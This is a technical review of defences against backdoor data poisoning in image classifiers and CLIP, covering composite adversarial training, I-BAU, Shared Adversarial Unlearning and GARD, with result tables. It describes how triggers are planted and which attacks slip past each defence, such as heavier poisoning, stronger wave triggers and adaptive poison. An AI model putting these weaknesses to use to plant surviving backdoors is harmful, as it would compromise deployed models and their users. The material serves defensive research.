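2. Run seven gradient steps on the first type's parameter, such as the rotation angle, and keep it within its allowed range.
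3. Pass the altered image to the next type, and continue until all six have acted.
4. Update the weights on the final image with its original label.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker also looks for the most damaging order.

| Training | Clean | Colour changes and rotation | The same with L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 44.2% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 87.0% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
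| Perceptual | 82.4% | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Composition | 82.1% | 66.6% | 21.8% |

Composition had an advantage in this test because it was the only method trained on the attacks in the last two columns. Its clean accuracy was about five points lower than that of L-infinity training, and its result against all six perturbations is still poor. Searching for the order also increased training time on eight graphics processors from 16 hours to 28. Hsiung and colleagues found training from scratch unstable, so they started from a network that already resisted L-infinity perturbations. A defender with poisoned data may not have a clean network to start from.

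L-infinity training halved accuracy under colour changes and rotation. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), a study of 21 attacks, found nearly the opposite. Training on norm-bounded perturbations improved robustness to most attacks that change an image's colours, geometry or other visible properties, while training on most of those attacks reduced robustness to norm-bounded ones. The results may differ because the studies used different attacks, but in both, training against one type could make a network less robust to another.

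### The proved trade-off between spatial and L-infinity robustness

*Can we have it all?* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) proves that a classifier cannot be highly robust to both random rotations and L-infinity perturbations on a certain kind of artificial data. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and consists of d + 1 numbers. The first number, x₀, equals y with probability p ≥ 1/2 and −y otherwise. The other d numbers are mostly noise, but each has a mean of 2/√d or −2/√d, depending on y and a fixed pattern of signs. Together, these very weak clues identify the label at least 97% of the time.

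A rotation moves the d weak clues around in a circle and leaves x₀ in place. An L-infinity perturbation of 4/√d can reverse all the weak clues at once, but for large d it is too small to flip x₀. The theorem states that

L-infinity accuracy ≤ 1 − ((1 − p)/p) × rotation accuracy

If p is 0.6, a classifier that labels 90% of randomly rotated examples correctly can label at most 1 − (0.4/0.6) × 0.9 = 40% correctly under the L-infinity attack. But a classifier that uses only x₀ gets 60% in both tests, because neither perturbation affects x₀. The theorem shows that no classifier can exceed p in both tests, but if p is high, a classifier can do well in both.

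The assumptions limit what the result implies for images. The rotations are random, whereas spatial adversarial training searches for the worst movement. In this artificial data, an L-infinity perturbation within the budget can also reproduce the statistical effect of a rotation, and the proof in the supplement to *Can we have it all?* relies on this. Rotating a photograph usually changes it by far more than a small L-infinity budget allows.

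Tramèr and Boneh had proved a harsher result for worst-case movement on similar data, where the attacker can move the strong clue x₀ to any of N positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels, for example, allow 49 positions. A classifier that relies on x₀ fails when the attacker hides it among the weak clues, and one that ignores the positions x₀ can occupy has only the weak clues left, which L-infinity noise can reverse. The average error over the two attacks is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N, so for large N no classifier does much better than guessing. The conflict is much milder in photographs, as their CIFAR-10 networks show with 65.7% worst-case accuracy over ten classes.

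Kamath and colleagues also trained on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and random rotations of up to 180 degrees in either direction.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity attack | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 80.1% | 44.9% | 33.1% |
| Rotations only | 85.0% | 0.0% | 83.8% |
| L-infinity first, then rotations | 85.5% | 0.0% | 84.0% |
| Rotations first, then L-infinity | 81.0% | 45.8% | 33.2% |
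| Both in each step | 54.6% | 32.8% | 53.7% |
| Both, with ranges that grow during training | 65.0% | 36.0% | 61.4% |

Training in two stages failed because the second stage erased what the network had learned in the first. Using both perturbations in each training step kept some of each kind of robustness, but clean accuracy was 25 points lower than with L-infinity training. Clean accuracy rose by about ten points when training started with milder perturbations and increased both ranges each time the learning rate dropped.

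A backdoor defender can expect to lose less than this, because turning photographs upside down is a drastic change, while the spatial budgets Gao and colleagues tried probably move any part of an image by less than two pixels. The failure of two-stage training could still matter to a defender who hopes to remove a patch trigger with one round of training and a blended trigger with the next.

### Patches combined with faint noise

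Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, combined a patch with L-infinity noise to protect object detectors, which locate the objects in an image and label them. Their perturbation is

δ = Apply(δₚ ⊙ M, x) + δ_g

where δₚ is the patch perturbation, M selects parts of the patch, "Apply" places them on the image x, and δ_g is noise over the whole image. The patch part can change pixel values by up to 64/255 and the noise by up to 4/255. Training proceeds as follows:

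1. For about half of the objects, choose a square at a random position within the object's bounding box.
2. Divide the square into 64 smaller ones and keep the half where the loss has the largest gradients.
3. Update the patch and the noise in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Use the same backward pass to update the detector's weights, which keeps the cost close to that of ordinary training.

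Li and colleagues tested the detectors on people carrying an adversarial patch (AdvPatch) or wearing clothes covered in an adversarial pattern (AdvTexture and AdvCaT). The scores are average precision, from 0 to 100, and a detection counts only if it overlaps the true bounding box enough.

| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
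| L-infinity only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches and noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Gradient-selected patches and noise | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on square patches alone did not help even against patches. Adding noise doubled the score against AdvPatch, but this simple combination did worse than L-infinity training alone against both kinds of clothing, AdvCaT and AdvTexture. Dividing the patch into small squares and keeping a random half of them gave 47.0 against AdvCaT, better than L-infinity training, but only 14.2 against AdvTexture, which was worse. The combination beat L-infinity training against both kinds of clothing only when gradients guided the choice of squares. Scores on unmodified images fell only slightly, from 96.2 to 95.4 on the photographs used for the patch test.

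Larger training patches were not a substitute for noise. In a version with 16 small squares instead of 64, doubling the patch's side length lowered the AdvPatch score from 78.3 to 63.4 and the AdvTexture score from 50.8 to 24.6. Li and colleagues suspect that a large patch leaves too little of the object for the detector to learn from.

The benefit also varied between detectors. With L-infinity training, DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, scored 0.0 against AdvTexture and 0.1 against AdvCaT. The combined method raised the AdvCaT score to 56.8, but the AdvTexture score only to 16.8.

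## Composite adversarial training: spatial and L-infinity perturbations together

Composite adversarial training (CAT) shifts the pixels of each training image slightly, adds L-infinity noise to the shifted image, and trains the network on the result. Gao and colleagues proposed it for defenders who do not know what kind of trigger to expect. In their 2022 tests on CIFAR-10, which planted seven triggers, each in a separate network, CAT cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 97.24% to 2.44%, while average clean accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%. In the 2023 journal version, CAT was less effective against a wave trigger and against patches on 5% or more of the training images.

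### The algorithm

Gao and colleagues give the full algorithm in the journal version. It has a spatial budget, an L-infinity budget and a mixing weight β. For each batch of training images, it works like this:

1. Search for the flow field w\* (a shift for every pixel) that raises the loss most within the spatial budget.
2. Mix w\* with a random flow field τ, in which every shift uses the full budget in a random direction: w̃ = βw\* + (1 − β)τ. Move the pixels of x by w̃ to get the image x′.
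3. Starting from x′, search for the change in pixel values u\* that raises the loss most within the L-infinity budget.
4. Mix u\* with a random change v, which raises or lowers every value by the full budget: ũ = βu\* + (1 − β)v. Add ũ to the moved image to get x″.
5. Update the network's weights on x″, with the label that x has in the dataset.

The second search starts from the moved image, so it can work on whatever the movement has left of the trigger.

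The random mixing is meant to recover some clean accuracy. The journal version uses β = 0.8 and an L-infinity budget of 4/255. If the search raises a pixel value by the full 4/255, mixing scales this down to 3.2/255 and then adds or subtracts 0.8/255, so the value rises by either 4/255 or 2.4/255. With β = 0.6, the rise could be as small as 0.8/255. That weight mostly failed when Gao and colleagues tried it on single perturbations. CAT also worked both with β = 0.9 and with no random part, but clean accuracy was slightly lower.

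Equation (3) of the journal version probably contains a misprint. It gives the final image as x″ = x + ũ, where x is the original image, although the search in step 3 starts from x′. As printed, the formula discards the spatial perturbation before the weight update, so the network trains only on images with L-infinity noise. Noise of this size doesn't remove patch triggers, but CAT did, so the experiments almost certainly used x′ + ũ. An implementation that follows the printed formula would not defend against patch triggers.

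The two versions of the work use different settings, and the journal version's budgets are twice as large.

| Setting | 2022 version | 2023 journal version |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity budget | 2/255 | 4/255 |
| Spatial budget | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Random mixing | None described | β = 0.8 |
| Patch triggers on CIFAR-10 | Three small patches, label-consistent patch | Checkerboard, label-consistent patch, Trojan-attack patch |
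| Whole-image triggers on CIFAR-10 | Blended cartoon, blended noise, warping | Blended cartoon, wave, warping |

### Comparison with four other defences

In the 2022 version, Gao and colleagues compared CAT with four earlier defences. Fine-pruning and neural attention distillation (NAD) need clean images to repair a network that already has a backdoor. Like CAT, DP-SGD and anti-backdoor learning (ABL) train a network from scratch on the poisoned data without clean images.

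- For fine-pruning, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, run clean images through the network, delete the neurons that respond least to them, and briefly retrain what is left on clean images.
- For NAD, the defender fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean images, about 5% of the training set in *Neural Attention Distillation*. The defender then trains the original network to respond to the same parts of each image as the copy does.
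- For DP-SGD, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, cap the size of the gradient that each training image contributes and add noise to it, so that a few poisoned images cannot dominate an update.
- For ABL, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, set aside the images that the network learns fastest, which tend to be the poisoned ones, and later train the network to unlearn them.

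On CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues put the patches on 1% of the training images and the whole-image triggers on 5%. All the attacks except the label-consistent one used false labels. The table gives the ASR for each trigger, with averages in the last two rows.

| Trigger | No defence | Fine-pruning | NAD | DP-SGD | ABL | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-by-3 checkerboard | 100.00% | 99.92% | 10.19% | 99.90% | 94.28% | 2.60% |
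| 2-by-2 checkerboard | 100.00% | 93.81% | 7.68% | 99.69% | 98.83% | 1.83% |
| 2-by-2 random patch | 98.54% | 96.25% | 18.62% | 4.13% | 88.01% | 1.40% |
| Label-consistent patch | 88.64% | 0.00% | 0.05% | 99.40% | 0.00% | 0.18% |
| Blended cartoon | 98.47% | 71.21% | 10.02% | 67.93% | 47.70% | 3.74% |
| Blended noise | 100.00% | 98.81% | 5.54% | 99.92% | 0.70% | 5.48% |
| Warping (*WaNet*) | 95.04% | 92.93% | 2.28% | 57.60% | 98.59% | 1.82% |
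| Average ASR | 97.24% | 79.00% | 7.77% | 75.51% | 61.16% | 2.44% |
| Average clean accuracy | 94.41% | 92.17% | 88.20% | 70.74% | 80.48% | 81.60% |

CAT's average ASR is about what a network with no backdoor would produce. A network with 81.6% clean accuracy misclassifies 18.4% of the test images. If these errors fall evenly across the nine wrong classes, about 2% of the images from other classes end up in the target class without any trigger.

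NAD came second, with an ASR about five points higher than CAT's and clean accuracy almost seven points higher. A defender with a few thousand trustworthy images might reasonably prefer it.

### Were the other defences at their best?

The gap between CAT and three of the other defences is probably smaller than the table suggests. Gao and colleagues tried 19 pruning ratios for fine-pruning and kept the network whose clean accuracy was closest to CAT's. For the 3-by-3 checkerboard, that network scored 94.14% against CAT's 81.28%. So none of the 19 ratios can have given an accuracy between about 68.4% and 94.1%, which means accuracy collapsed between two neighbouring ratios. A ratio in that gap might have removed more of the backdoor. Against the label-consistent patch, where the chosen network had lost nine points of accuracy, fine-pruning brought the ASR down to zero. (It had also lost five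 points against the warping trigger, though, and the backdoor survived.)

ABL was at a larger disadvantage. In the first stage of training, Li and colleagues push the loss on an image back up whenever it falls below 0.5. The network learns poisoned images so quickly that their loss drops below this level anyway, which separates them from the clean ones. Gao and colleagues set the threshold to 0, which they say gave a better detection rate. But the loss is never negative, so a threshold of 0 disables the mechanism, and Li and colleagues had found that picking out low-loss images alone was ineffective. ABL also isolates 1% of the images, assuming that the attacker has poisoned far more, such as 10%. When the attacker has poisoned only 1%, any mistake in the selection makes the network unlearn clean images.

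Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train a Backdoor-Robust Model on a Poisoned Dataset*, retested fine-pruning and ABL with 5% of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned and an ABL threshold of 0.8. ABL removed a patch completely and left a blended cartoon with an ASR of 5.71%, but it failed against the wave (48.35%) and warping (88.57%). Fine-pruning failed against all four triggers, with ASRs between 62% and 99%. These results support Gao and colleagues' conclusion about fine-pruning, but ABL handled patches far better than in their table, at least when more of the data was poisoned.

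Hong and colleagues evaluated DP-SGD against two attacks that lower a network's overall accuracy and one that makes it misclassify particular images. None of the three uses a trigger at test time, so DP-SGD's erratic results here, from 4% for one patch to almost 100% for another of the same size, do not contradict that study's findings.

### CIFAR-100 and the loss of accuracy

Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100, with patches on 0.5% of the training images, blended triggers on 3% and warping on 5%.

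| Trigger | No defence | Fine-pruning | NAD | DP-SGD | ABL | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-by-3 checkerboard | 99.72% | 48.91% | 20.06% | 99.87% | 0.00% | 1.61% |
| 2-by-2 checkerboard | 99.65% | 92.92% | 6.34% | 4.28% | 71.93% | 0.57% |
| 2-by-2 random patch | 96.45% | 93.63% | 66.89% | 3.66% | 76.39% | 0.46% |
| Label-consistent patch | 98.71% | 0.00% | 0.19% | 95.88% | 85.95% | 0.04% |
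| Blended cartoon | 94.45% | 14.25% | 0.54% | 21.63% | 0.69% | 6.69% |
| Blended noise | 99.91% | 0.34% | 12.39% | 67.56% | 0.08% | 22.88% |
| Warping (*WaNet*) | 96.03% | 57.25% | 39.18% | 43.10% | 80.59% | 5.94% |
| Average ASR | 97.85% | 43.90% | 20.80% | 48.00% | 45.09% | 5.46% |
| Average clean accuracy | 75.89% | 60.29% | 61.80% | 23.24% | 64.32% | 56.18% |

CAT again had the lowest average ASR, but this time it did not remove every backdoor. A clean network of the same accuracy would misclassify only about 0.4% of images into the target class, since its errors would be spread over 99 wrong classes. The ASRs for the patch triggers are close to that level. Those for the three whole-image triggers are well above it, and blended noise still succeeded 22.88% of the time. Fine-pruning and ABL both cut the ASR for blended noise to less than 1%, so this trigger isn't especially hard to remove.

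One reason may be the L-infinity budget of 2/255, half the budget that removed the blended cartoon when Gao and colleagues trained on L-infinity perturbations alone. Another may be the amount of poison relative to the size of a class. A CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, and poisoning 3% of the dataset adds 1,500 images with the target label. About three quarters of the images with that label then contain the trigger, so learning even a weakened form of it greatly reduces the training loss. In CIFAR-10, real images of the target class outnumbered the blended ones by two to one.

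The loss of accuracy is also larger on CIFAR-100, where the share of clean images the network misclassifies rises from 24% to 44%. This would rule CAT out for many uses. Gao and colleagues call the accuracy loss CAT's main limitation.

Most of this loss in clean accuracy seems to come from the spatial perturbation. On CIFAR-10 with the 3-by-3 checkerboard, spatial training alone at the same budget gave 84.21% clean accuracy, and CAT gave 81.28%. Spatial training had therefore already lowered accuracy by ten points, and adding the L-infinity perturbation lowered it by about three more. Theory would have allowed for a much worse result. In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) proved that in a simple statistical setting no linear classifier achieves more than trivial accuracy against an attacker who composes the two perturbations.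 A backdoor defender needs less robustness than that, because the network only has to stop relying on the trigger, not withstand every composed attack.

### Which pairs of perturbations work

To check that CAT needs both types of perturbation, Gao and colleagues trained networks on each type alone. As in their earlier tests, L-infinity training failed on the checkerboard trigger and spatial training failed on the blended cartoon trigger. Only the combination removed all the triggers in the test.

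They then tried three other pairs of perturbation types against the checkerboard, label-consistent patch, blended cartoon and warping triggers. Combining spatial perturbations with either L2 or perceptual perturbations worked about as well as CAT. Combining L-infinity with perceptual perturbations removed the cartoon and warping triggers but not the two patch triggers.

Each of the four combinations removed exactly the triggers that at least one of its two perturbation types removed alone. L-infinity and perceptual training fail on the same triggers, so combining them does not help. The choice of types therefore matters more than their number, and a defender gains most from adding a type that removes triggers the first one misses. L-infinity, L2 and perceptual perturbations are roughly interchangeable as partners for the spatial one, so L-infinity is the practical choice because its search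 is the simplest.

These experiments do not show that both changes must be in the same image. Gao and colleagues cite the work on max and average training and on multi steepest descent, but they report no comparison with any of them. Training on a moved image and a noisy image separately might remove the same triggers with less loss of accuracy, because no single training image would carry both changes. Gao and colleagues also report no test of applying the changes in the reverse order or of combining three types.

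### Wave triggers and heavier poisoning

Using the larger budgets from the journal version, Gao and colleagues tested CAT against six triggers on CIFAR-10. They poisoned 1% of the images for the checkerboard, the label-consistent patch and the wave (SIN), 5% for the cartoon and warping triggers, and 0.2% for the Trojan-attack patch. CAT brought the ASR below 10% for every trigger except the wave, where it fell substantially but stayed above 10%.

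The L-infinity budget can explain this. When Gao and colleagues trained on L-infinity perturbations alone, they needed 12/255 to remove the wave, but CAT uses 4/255. The linear trigger detector described earlier gives a rough idea of how much the smaller budget matters. If the wave has the amplitude of 20 (on a 0 to 255 scale) that its inventors used on traffic signs, it changes each pixel value by 12.7 on average. A perturbation of 4 cancels 31% of that, and perturbing the clean images in the opposite direction cancels another 31%, leaving 37% of the difference between triggered and clean images. For the blended cartoon, the same budget leaves about 22%. A budget of 12 would eliminate the difference for the wave, but it would also lower accuracy further, since L-infinity training at 12/255 gave only about 78% before any spatial perturbation was added.

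Gao and colleagues also raised the proportion of images with the checkerboard. At 5% and 10%, CAT lowered the ASR considerably but no longer removed the backdoor. This was expected, because spatial training alone had failed against false labels at 10% with a budget of 0.075, and CAT uses 0.05. Zhao and Wressnegger's A-ABL, which filters the data before training, left patch triggers with an ASR of about 1% at 10% poisoning. Such filters work better with more poison, because the network learns the trigger more strongly and the poisoned images stand out more.

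An attacker can defeat the L-infinity part of the defence with a stronger whole-image trigger, and the spatial part by poisoning more images. The defender can raise either budget in response, but this lowers clean accuracy whether or not the data contain any poison.

The heavier poisoning did not defeat CAT everywhere. Gao and colleagues describe its results as competitive with the other defences on the ten-class ImageNet subset, with a 10-by-10 patch or blended noise on 5% of the images. They also plotted the internal activations of CIFAR-10 networks, where the poisoned images formed a separate cluster after ordinary training but not after CAT. This is consistent with the CAT networks no longer treating the trigger as a feature, though a two-dimensional plot is only suggestive evidence.

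### The adaptive test

An attacker who knows that the defender uses adversarial training might design the poison to get around it. Gao and colleagues tested this in the 2022 version with an attack that keeps the trigger out of the training data. The attacker makes small changes δ to 1% of the training images, all from the target class, and chooses the changes so that the finished network will respond to a trigger t that it has never seen:

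min over δ of Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ + t; θ(δ)), y_t)

Here y_t is the target label, and θ(δ) is the weights the defender gets from adversarial training on the altered data. Solving this exactly would take a full training run for every candidate δ. Gao and colleagues instead used gradient matching, which adjusts δ so that training on the altered images moves the weights in nearly the same direction as training on triggered images would. They adjusted δ 250 times and retrained their stand-in network four times during the process.

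| Largest change to a poisoned image | ASR, ordinary training | ASR, L-infinity training at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1.66% | 2.79% |
| 8/255 | 25.10% | 2.67% |
| 16/255 | 48.68% | 2.49% |

The attack failed completely against adversarial training, but this is weak evidence for CAT because the test used only L-infinity training, without spatial perturbations. The attack was also weak, succeeding less than half the time at its strongest against an undefended network, compared with 100% for the ordinary checkerboard attack. Gao and colleagues suspect that their optimisation problem was too hard to solve well. If so, the attack's failure owes as much to poor optimisation as to the defence.

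An attacker who knew the defender was using L-infinity training at 8/255 would not need any of this, because a simple checkerboard patch survives such training, as Gao and colleagues' experiments show. A serious adaptive test of CAT would likewise start from attacks already known to weaken it, such as a stronger wave or a patch on 5% of the images. It would also include a plain patch with no fine pattern for pixel shifts to blur, and a trigger that is faint in the training data and stronger at test time. Gao and colleagues report no results for CAT against either of these last two.

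### Later tests

No other group appears to have published a rerun of CAT between 2024 and 2026. Pu and colleagues cite it but leave it out of their comparison of eight defences, and it is not among the 17 defences in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*. All the numbers above therefore come from CAT's designers.

Backdoor defences often do worse when somebody else tests them. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate these defences, found that over 73% of them had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and that the great majority had been tested only against older attacks with false labels. When the reviewers reran selected defences on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, performance dropped substantially. CAT has at least some results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and against a clean-label patch.

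*Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) tested the L-infinity half of composite training, at 8/255, against several newer clean-label attacks, including a new one. It also tested DP-SGD and other defences. The defences lowered both the ASR and the networks' accuracy. A strengthened version of the new attack did better against both L-infinity training and DP-SGD, so an attacker who prepares for these defences can recover some of the lost ASR.

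Pu and colleagues' own defence uses perturbations to find the poisoned images, then trains normally on the rest. They put small adversarial patches on the training images and treat those whose predictions change most as clean. They make the network unlearn these images, which leaves it responding mainly to the trigger, and then use it to sort the whole dataset into clean and poisoned images. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, the average ASR over five triggers was 0.53%, and clean accuracy fell by about two points, from 87.12% to 85.14%, compared with almost 13 points for CAT. The two losses are not strictly comparable because Pu and colleagues' undefended networks were less accurate than Gao and colleagues', but a difference of this size suggests that perturbing every training image sacrifices a lot of clean accuracy to neutralise a few poisoned images.

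The closest later test of the pairing idea is *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a method for repairing CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It combines L-infinity noise with adversarial patches instead of pixel shifts. For each clean image, the method searches separately for the noise (up to 8/255) and the 32-by-32 patch that most change CLIP's internal representation. It then fine-tunes CLIP so that both altered images have the same representation as the original.

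The ablation study removed each part of the method in turn and tested it on two backdoors in separate models. BadCLIP's trigger is an optimised 16-by-16 patch, and BadVision's is a faint perturbation over the whole image.

| Fine-tuning | ASR, BadCLIP (patch) | ASR, BadVision (whole image) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.94% | 99.56% |
| Clean images only | 99.90% | 73.87% |
| Adversarial patches | 0.31% | 36.63% |
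| L-infinity noise | 99.84% | 0.97% |
| Both | 0.82% | 0.63% |

As in Gao and colleagues' ablation, each perturbation type removes one backdoor and fails on the other, and the pair removes both. Finding this pattern in a different kind of model, with a different perturbation for the patches, makes it more convincing. Since Wang and colleagues apply the two perturbations to separate copies of each image, their result also shows that a pair can work without both being applied to the same copy, at least for repair.

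They also looked at why the perturbation type has to match the trigger type. In the model with the whole-image backdoor, searching for the worst noise raised the average probability of the target class by 30.61 percentage points, although the search was not given the target class. Searching for the worst patch raised it by 0.03 points. In the model with the patch backdoor, the patch search raised it by 3.43 points and the noise search by 0.11. The search patch was in the centre of the image and twice as wide as the real trigger in the corner, so it could expose the trigger without reproducing it.

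The method reduced ASR to below 1% for all six attacks on two versions of CLIP, including the wave trigger, which CAT had only weakened. Its noise budget is twice CAT's, which may have helped. Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points in one version and 6.2 in the other.

Wang and colleagues' adaptive tests are also much stronger than the one in the CAT experiments. Both tests targeted the full combined defence. In one, the attacker repeatedly ran a few steps of the defence while planting the backdoor and trained the backdoor to survive them. In the other, the attacker trained the model to hide the changes in representation that the defence is designed to detect. These attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time before the repair and less than 1% after it.

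Unlike CAT, the method needs clean data. Wang and colleagues used 20,000 clean images. With only 1,000, the ASR after repair was 14.62% for the patch backdoor and 87.59% for the whole-image backdoor.

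## Repairing a backdoored image classifier with adversarial examples

Composite adversarial training needs the poisoned training set. Some purification methods instead start from a trained network and a few thousand clean images. They search for perturbations that affect the network the way the trigger would, then train the network to ignore them.

When repairing a backdoored classifier, a perturbation has to substitute for a trigger that is absent from the image, whereas during training on poisoned data it only has to damage a trigger that is already there. A type of perturbation can therefore work well in one setting and badly in the other.

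### One perturbation for every image

A white square in the corner works on almost any picture. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, therefore look for a single perturbation δ that does the most damage when added to all the clean images at once. Their method, I-BAU, solves

min over θ of max over δ of H(δ, θ), with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ C

H(δ, θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ)

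In ordinary adversarial training, each image has its own perturbation δ. The search for δ raises the loss on the correct labels because the defender does not know the target class.

I-BAU's L2 bound C is 10, about five times the largest L2 budget that Gao and colleagues tried. I-BAU can use such a large bound because all images share one perturbation. It cannot be tailored to each image, so the network can learn to ignore it with little loss of accuracy. On traffic signs, Zeng and colleagues tried bounds from 0.5 to no limit, and clean accuracy barely changed. The trigger was a watermark with an L2 size of 8.7, and I-BAU removed it effectively when the bound was above that size.

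### Why I-BAU needs the implicit hypergradient

The obvious procedure is to find the worst δ, hold it fixed while updating the weights, and repeat. Zeng and colleagues ran this 20 times. The attack success rate (ASR) fell slowly and erratically, and varied widely between runs. One cause is that the standard algorithm for finding a shared perturbation adds up perturbations computed for single images, which can cancel out.

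Holding δ fixed causes a second problem. When the weights change, the δ that the search would return changes too, so a change in the weights affects the loss in two ways:

total gradient = ∇_θ H + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ ∇_δ H

The first term is the direct effect of the weights on the loss, with δ held fixed. The second term is their indirect effect, since changing the weights shifts δ, which changes the loss. If the search has reached a peak, a small shift in δ does not change the loss, so ∇_δ H is zero and the second term disappears. If the search has stopped partway up, the second term is not zero, and leaving it out gives the wrong update.

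A toy loss with one weight and a one-number perturbation illustrates this:

H(δ, θ) = θδ − δ²/2

With θ = 2, the peak is at δ = 2, and the correct gradient for the weight is 2. Suppose the search stops halfway, at δ = 1.

- The direct effect is δ = 1, only half the correct gradient.
- The loss is still rising with δ, at a rate of θ − δ = 1.
- The peak lies at δ = θ, so it moves by 1 when θ moves by 1. The indirect effect is therefore 1 × 1 = 1.
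- The sum is 2, which is correct even though the search was incomplete.

For a network, I-BAU estimates dδ/dθ from the second derivatives of the loss:

dδ/dθ = −(∇²_δδ H)⁻¹ ∇²_δθ H

This formula comes from the implicit function theorem, and the total gradient computed with it is called the implicit hypergradient. Finding the exact inverse would take a lot of computation, so Zeng and colleagues approximate it with five steps of an iterative solver.

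The mathematical justification is incomplete. The formula is guaranteed to be exact only at a peak, where the correction is not needed. It also works partway up in the toy example because that loss is quadratic, but a network's loss is not. Zeng and colleagues argue that optimisation methods using second derivatives usually tolerate errors in those derivatives. Their experiments are more persuasive. Against a patch trigger, the ASR fell quickly and fairly smoothly in repeated runs, and a single weight update could be enough.

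### I-BAU in its designers' tests

Zeng and colleagues planted each of seven triggers in a separate small network by poisoning 20% of the training data. They then repaired the networks with 5,000 clean images. Before repair, every trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) above 98%.

| Trigger | ASR after repair, CIFAR-10 | ASR after repair, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| White square (*BadNets*) | 12.30% | 3.32% |
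| Trojan-attack square | 9.82% | 5.11% |
| Trojan-attack watermark | 3.42% | 2.55% |
| Blended cartoon | 12.96% | 5.01% |
| Smooth whole-image pattern | 18.30% | 0.22% |
| Faint pattern with a limit on the number of pixels | 9.54% | 0.42% |
| Faint pattern with an L2 limit | 7.48% | 0.45% |
| Average | 10.55% | 2.44% |

Clean accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.5 points from about 85% on CIFAR-10 and rose slightly on traffic signs, where the clean images served as extra training data.

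The CIFAR-10 results are less impressive than they look. A clean network with the same accuracy as the repaired one should have an ASR of only about 2%, but Zeng and colleagues treat 10% as random guessing among ten classes. Some of the backdoor therefore probably survived, unless the test also counted target-class images. They also report I-BAU's results at the point where its accuracy had fallen to about the level of the best competing defence. A real defender could not use that as a stopping rule.

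With less clean data, accuracy fell before the attack success rate (ASR) rose. For the watermark trigger on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 84.92% before the repair. Repairing with 500 clean images gave an ASR of 5.20% and a clean accuracy of 80.07%, while 100 images gave an ASR of 4.00% and a clean accuracy of 76.9%.

### Unlearning only the examples that fool both networks

Wei, Zhang and colleagues, in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023), return to a separate perturbation for each image but use only shared adversarial examples, which the original network and the network being repaired both assign to the same wrong class. Suppose the backdoor's target class is "bird". The original network classifies a horse with the trigger as a bird, and the network being repaired does the same as long as the backdoor survives, so the image is a shared adversarial example. If the network being repaired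 classifies a perturbed horse as a ship but the original still classifies it as a horse, the perturbation is not a working trigger, and learning to resist it may reduce accuracy without helping to remove the backdoor.

Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU) keeps a frozen copy of the original network and, for each batch of clean images, works like this:

1. For each image, use five PGD steps to find a perturbation that makes the two networks' output probabilities agree. The search also tries to raise both networks' loss on the correct label, but gives this a hundredth of the weight.
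2. If the frozen network puts the perturbed image in a wrong class, lower the repaired network's probability for that class.
3. In the same update, train the repaired network on the unmodified images with their correct labels.

Wei and colleagues replaced each half of the method in turn with the corresponding part of ordinary adversarial training. The table shows the results for a blended trigger on Tiny ImageNet, after 20 passes through the clean data.

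| Search | Training on the perturbed images | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Avoid the original network's wrong class | 51.47% | 1.02% |
| Shared | Learn the correct label | 38.35% | 1.77% |
| Ordinary | Avoid the original network's wrong class | 53.16% | 69.22% |
| Ordinary | Learn the correct label | 46.39% | 38.03% |

The shared search removed the backdoor, and the milder training goal preserved accuracy. But this goal only requires the network to avoid one wrong answer, so the network may choose another. After SAU repaired CIFAR-10 networks, they correctly classified only 64.89% of images with the blended trigger and 57.96% of those with the wave trigger, though the attacks almost never succeeded.

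### The containment condition and the risk bound

Let S be the perturbation set and g(x) the triggered version of image x. SAU's theory assumes containment:

g(x) − x ∈ S for every clean image x

Three quantities matter, each a share of the clean images outside the target class:

- **Backdoor risk:** the repaired network gives g(x) the target label.
- **Shared adversarial risk:** some perturbation in S makes both networks give x the same wrong label.
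- **Adversarial risk:** some perturbation in S makes the repaired network give x any wrong label.

Suppose the trigger worked on all these images in the original network. Then

backdoor risk ≤ shared adversarial risk ≤ adversarial risk

The first inequality holds because every image that counts towards the backdoor risk also counts towards the shared adversarial risk. The repaired and original networks both give the triggered version of such an image the target label, which is wrong for that image, so the triggered version is a shared adversarial example. By containment, the trigger's change also lies in S. The second inequality holds because the repaired network misclassifies every shared adversarial example.

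Here is an example with ten images from outside the target class, partway through a repair:

| Images | Trigger still works | A shared adversarial example exists | Any adversarial example exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 to 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6 to 8 | No | No | Yes |
| 9 and 10 | No | No | No |

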